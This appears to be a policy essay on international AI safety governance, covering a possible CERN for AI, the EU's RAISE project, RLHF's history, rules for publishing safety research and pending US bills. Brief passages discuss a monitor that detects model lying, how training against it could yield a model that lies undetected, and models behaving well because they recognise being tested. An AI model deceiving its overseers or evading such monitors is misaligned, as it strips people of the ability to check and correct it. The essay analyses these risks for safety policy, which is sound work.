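Governments could enforce a ban on models that are good at AI research in two ways. They could require permission for every very large training run, or allow such runs and punish anyone whose model proved good at AI research. Requiring permission is safer because inspectors see the model before it is finished. Punishing developers afterwards leaves companies freer, but by then someone may already have used or stolen the model.

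This plan would have been easier to adopt a few years ago. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, so the rule would take away a tool that at least one developer uses every day. Governments could instead restrict only full automation, but developers would then have a strong incentive to blur the distinction between a very good research assistant and an automated researcher.

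Forethought's series also sketches an emergency version for governments that fail to agree on a project in advance. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. CERN's founders needed about four and a half years for a treaty about physics, so governments would have to do most of the drafting before the month began.

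### What Europe has built so far

The EU has adopted the CERN comparison, but its project is much smaller. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing, data, training and grants. InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025) reports that RAISE's pilot phase has €107 million from Horizon Europe, including €75 million for research and doctoral networks. The Commission also wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. It plans to expand RAISE in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*.

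A separate €600 million will buy researchers time in the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes a plan for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money. The Commission expects to choose the sites by early 2027, start construction later that year and open them within 18 months. Researchers may therefore have to wait until 2029 for some of the computing.

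RAISE mostly helps scientists use AI to study other subjects, such as cancer and earthquakes. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that in October 2026 RAISE began collecting pledges of models, computing, data and training from companies including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral. In one of the first partnerships, CERN will work with Mistral, a French developer, on Flare, a model of particle collisions. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the partners gave no budget or timeline. Flare could be very useful to physicists, but it does not address the safety of frontier AI.

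In February 2026 two leaders of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, accused the Commission of diluting the idea. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, identify what they think made CERN successful: a treaty, independence, a council with political and scientific delegates, stable public money, a single site, and scientists who visit and then go home. RAISE has little of this, and the Centre for Future Generations' plan has only some of it:

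| | CERN | RAISE | Centre for Future Generations' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | Pilot project in an EU research programme | EU joint undertaking |
| Who is in charge | Council with two delegates from each member | European Commission, working with member states | Board of national political representatives |
| Money | Public, with long commitments | €107 million for the pilot, plus gifts from companies | €30–35 billion for three years, partly private |
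| Location | Concentrated near Geneva | None | A central site, computing hubs and outside partners |
| Exchange of scientists | Visitors from all the member states | Research and doctoral networks | Partner institutions and in-house teams |

Hoos and Irgens are right that RAISE isn't a CERN. But CAIRNE's member laboratories would probably benefit from a bigger project, and a treaty wouldn't supply the condition that AI lacks most. Hoos and Irgens want a CERN for AI to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. A laboratory with that purpose would have trouble publishing everything it discovered, because European companies would lose their advantage once American and Chinese companies read the results.

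CERN's openness would suit a narrower laboratory that worked only on safety, because its members would mostly gain when rivals used its tests and monitoring methods and would have much less reason to hide them. The laboratory could start with far less than €30 billion. It would not change the race itself, but it would make precautions less burdensome for everyone in it.

### Hassabis and the last steps to AGI

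Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and helped to start the race, is one of the best-known supporters of a CERN for AI. He has said he would have liked the best scientists to build the last stages of AGI together in a "CERN-like effort", understanding each step before taking the next. In the interview described in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he accepted that this might take a decade or even two longer.

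Ten years is a long delay by Bostrom's reasoning, because about 620 million people would die in that time and AGI might have saved many of them. Hassabis answers that specialised systems could deliver much of the benefit earlier. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the shapes of proteins, so it can help researchers find drugs without bringing anyone closer to losing control of AI. Hassabis imagined scientists building many such systems while they worked carefully on AGI.

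But Hassabis was describing a path he had wanted and the industry didn't take. ChatGPT's success in 2022 drew Google into a commercial race, and his company has released frontier models since. In February 2026 he still called for international collaboration on AI's risks and expected AGI in five to eight years (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). If negotiating another laboratory took as long as it did for CERN, the laboratory would, by his estimate, have between a few months and three and a half years to do its research before AGI arrived.

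By August, as he gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind, Hassabis was promoting a testing body that would be easier to set up than a shared laboratory. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that he wants this independent, industry-funded body to test frontier models before release and intervene if they show dangerous abilities. Developers could keep competing and would not have to hand their research to a shared laboratory.

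## How research results reach the companies that race

A testing body like the one Hassabis wants would need good tests, and developers would need methods that help their models pass. An independent research programme could supply both, but its results would improve safety only once developers applied them to their own models.

### From a paper to a deployed model

Suppose a university group builds a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and detects when the model is lying. On an open-weight model, it catches 90% of lies. The group has to publish the monitor with code that other people can run, but it may hesitate because a careless developer could use the monitor in training and end up with a model that lies without setting it off.

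The developer's own staff then usually have to test whether the monitor works on a frontier model, so a good outside idea may have to wait until an employee has time to try it.

The monitor also has to be cheap. Anthropic's compute bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter. If half of that went on running models, a monitor that added 5% to the cost of running them would cost about $250 million a quarter, while one that added 0.1% would cost about $5 million.

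Finally, executives have to decide to use the monitor, perhaps just before a launch that using it would delay. If a result has a 60% chance of passing each of these four stages, its overall chance is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A programme can improve the odds by doing some of the developer's work, such as hiring engineers to test the monitor on several large open models and make it cheaper to run. Raising the chance at one stage from 60% to 90% raises the overall chance to about 19%.

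A developer's concern for its reputation can help at the last stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and the tactic probably works better for well-known practices than for an obscure monitor. He also thinks the tactic works best for the leading company, which gives a safety-minded developer another reason to race.

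### A safety method that sold chatbots

Developers readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed and which became a basis of commercial chatbots.

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

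1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI nonprofit's board, first wrote about training AI with human feedback in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he wanted to get a basic method working before trying harder ones. He had planned to simulate the feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

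Geoffrey Irving, now at Resolution, joined OpenAI that year and pushed to use the method on language models. His team finished its first such project in 2019. By early 2022, OpenAI had found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The extra training for the full-size model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

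RLHF took about five years to go from the first paper to a mass-market product, even though its inventors worked at AI companies and could try it on their employers' models. Developers can adopt an outside group's method sooner if it saves them work. In May 2023 Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, which uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. Meta used it in Llama 3, which came out eleven months later.

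### Did human feedback speed up the race?

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solutions, and that more ambitious methods such as debate use much of the same machinery. RLHF also made it easier for researchers to create and study realistic examples of models misleading the people who supervise them.

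Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did a lot of harm. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT advanced capability research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

Christiano gives more credit to the product's design. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thinks training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that the public would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4. His "wild guess" is that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

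Habryka and Christiano disagree mainly about what would have happened without the alignment researchers. Habryka said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other capability-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF before ChatGPT. In fact, DeepMind had also used it by September 2022 to train a chatbot called Sparrow. But Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, helped lead that project, so Sparrow is weak evidence that other people would have had the same idea. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him.

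If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers did little to speed up the race, but they also deserve little credit for making chatbots safer.

Both the $10 billion and the few days are guesses. If Christiano is roughly right, the research was worthwhile as long as it brought better protective methods forward by more than a few days, which seems likely. The research is much harder to defend if it hastened dangerous AI by several months. Either way, RLHF is poor evidence that companies will adopt safety methods that don't help them sell anything. It also left much of the alignment problem unsolved, since it can't correct mistakes that people miss.

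### What a safety programme should publish

A safety programme will sometimes find another method like RLHF that makes models safer and more useful. It should publish the method, by the test of differential development, if doing so hastens protection more than danger.

Let *T*<sub>s</sub> be the number of months by which publication speeds up the method's use for safety, and *T*<sub>c</sub> the number by which it speeds up its use for capability. If each month of earlier use brings protection forward by *a* months and danger forward by *b* months, the programme should publish when

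*aT*<sub>s</sub> > *bT*<sub>c</sub>.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, so that an early start helps capability research twice as much as safety research. Without publication, companies would find the commercial use in two months, but nobody would find the safety use for a year. Publishing brings protection forward by 1.2 months and danger by 0.4, a net gain of 0.8 months. If companies would also have needed a year to find the commercial use, publishing brings danger forward by 2.4 months and protection by only 1.2, so the programme should not publish.

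Nobody can measure these quantities well, but researchers can often guess which use other people would find first. A method with an obvious commercial use may therefore be safer to publish than one whose commercial use is hard to spot. This suggests the following rules:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| A test, or proof that a safety method fails | Publish at once, but keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them |
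| A safety method with little commercial value | Publish at once, with working code |
| A method with both uses that companies will soon find anyway | Publish, and explain the safety use in detail |
| A method with both uses that companies would probably miss for years | Publish the safety findings but hold back the recipe |
| A way around existing safeguards | Tell developers first, then publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days |

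The fourth rule is the hardest to follow, because developers who need the recipe to make their models safer could also use it to race. The programme could share the recipe with every developer's safety team on condition that they use it only for safety, but could not check whether they complied.

Researchers shouldn't decide alone what to publish, since they gain from publishing. A small panel with outside members could decide instead, with a one-month deadline so that it couldn't bury an embarrassing result by delaying its review. Funders that sell AI products shouldn't have a vote. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for dangerous uses. Developers can also check new methods before using them. According to Mathur, before Anthropic uses major improvements to its algorithms in training, it assesses whether they would make a model less safe or harder to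 monitor.

### Rules and warnings

A safety method that is expensive and doesn't improve the product will probably spread only if a rule requires it. The closest thing to an example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks. An early version of the idea from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, inspired Anthropic's 2023 policy. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks.

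State legislators then started to make this compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. California passed its bill in September 2025, and New York and Illinois also had frontier safety laws by September 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

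California's law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but mostly lets them choose their own methods. There is still no clear example of a law requiring developers to use a particular alignment method from an independent programme.

Research can also justify delaying a model by showing that it is dangerous or that its safeguards don't work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run is a weaker example, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Neither company was responding to research from an independent programme.

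An outside group would find it harder to persuade a company to wait. It can publish a warning, which is one reason Resolution wanted to be independent, but the company can answer that the test was unrealistic or that it has since changed the model. A warning would be harder to dismiss if the company had agreed in advance which test result would make it stop, and if another team could repeat the test. Anthropic made such warnings easier to dismiss when it dropped its promise to stop at certain thresholds.

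### Should enforcement come first?

All this supports an objection to putting research first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will. If nobody has to use an expensive safety method, inventing a better one may change very little. The paper says governments should agree on a treaty with red lines (limits that no developer may cross), then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argues that a new laboratory would use up political attention while companies kept racing.

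On this view, governments don't have to wait for researchers to settle the details. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every technical threshold, and set up an office to work on them afterwards. Governments also have some political support to build on. China's premier has said that AI development needs a red line, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight.

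This is a good argument against waiting for a complete theory of alignment before passing laws. Governments don't need a breakthrough in alignment to require developers to report incidents, protect their models from theft and keep a way to shut them down. The case for urgency is also strong if dangerous AI is two or three years away, because a new laboratory might only just have finished hiring by then.

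But many red lines are useless without a test for whether a model has crossed them. A ban on models that deceive their developers requires a way to detect deception, and a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Nuclear diplomats had a similar problem in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They didn't ban underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. ARPA was already paying for research on how to tell them apart, including a worldwide network of seismometers, and the results later made limits on underground tests easier to enforce.

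History doesn't support a fixed order either. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer thirteen years after chemists warned about the gases that damage it.

AI regulators already need more research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request suggests that these tools do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory tests would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough staff and tools to keep up with new models.

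A shortage of testers would be especially harmful under the American AI Security Act, a current bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Faster tests would help the agency finish more reviews in time, so fewer models could be deployed before their review was complete.

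Research and enforcement can also go ahead together, since alignment research and treaty negotiation require different skills. They compete for some donors' money and some politicians' time, and a developer might use unfinished research as an excuse to postpone rules. The best answer is to pass the rules that officials can already enforce and let regulators add tests as researchers develop them.

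### The American bills

Congress has not yet required any of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Demand it would create |
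|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Tests for the standards, and methods that help models pass |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve a model before release | Mostly tests, plus safety methods if approval depends on them |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Audits and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Mostly better ways to audit developers |

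The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for alignment research. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A developer that expected a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion could justify spending up to $50 million a year to remove that risk. Safety methods that don't improve the product would then have commercial value.

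Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Under the rates used earlier, the chance that dangerous AI arrives within 18 months is 36% if *h* = 0.3 and 3% if *h* = 0.02. Researchers could use the time to develop tests, but they would need funding before they knew the final standards.

The FRONTIER Act would create less demand for alignment methods because a company could pass an audit by following its own weak rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Act's new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would need ways to measure how much of the research people still control.

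A strong AI law will be hard to pass even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, could veto it. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

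California may create demand sooner. It has passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom released recommendations in November for mandatory safety testing during training, development and deployment, though these are not yet law.

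The most immediate demand comes from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The first auditors will have to choose from the tests that exist this winter, so a programme with a good test should offer it to them now.
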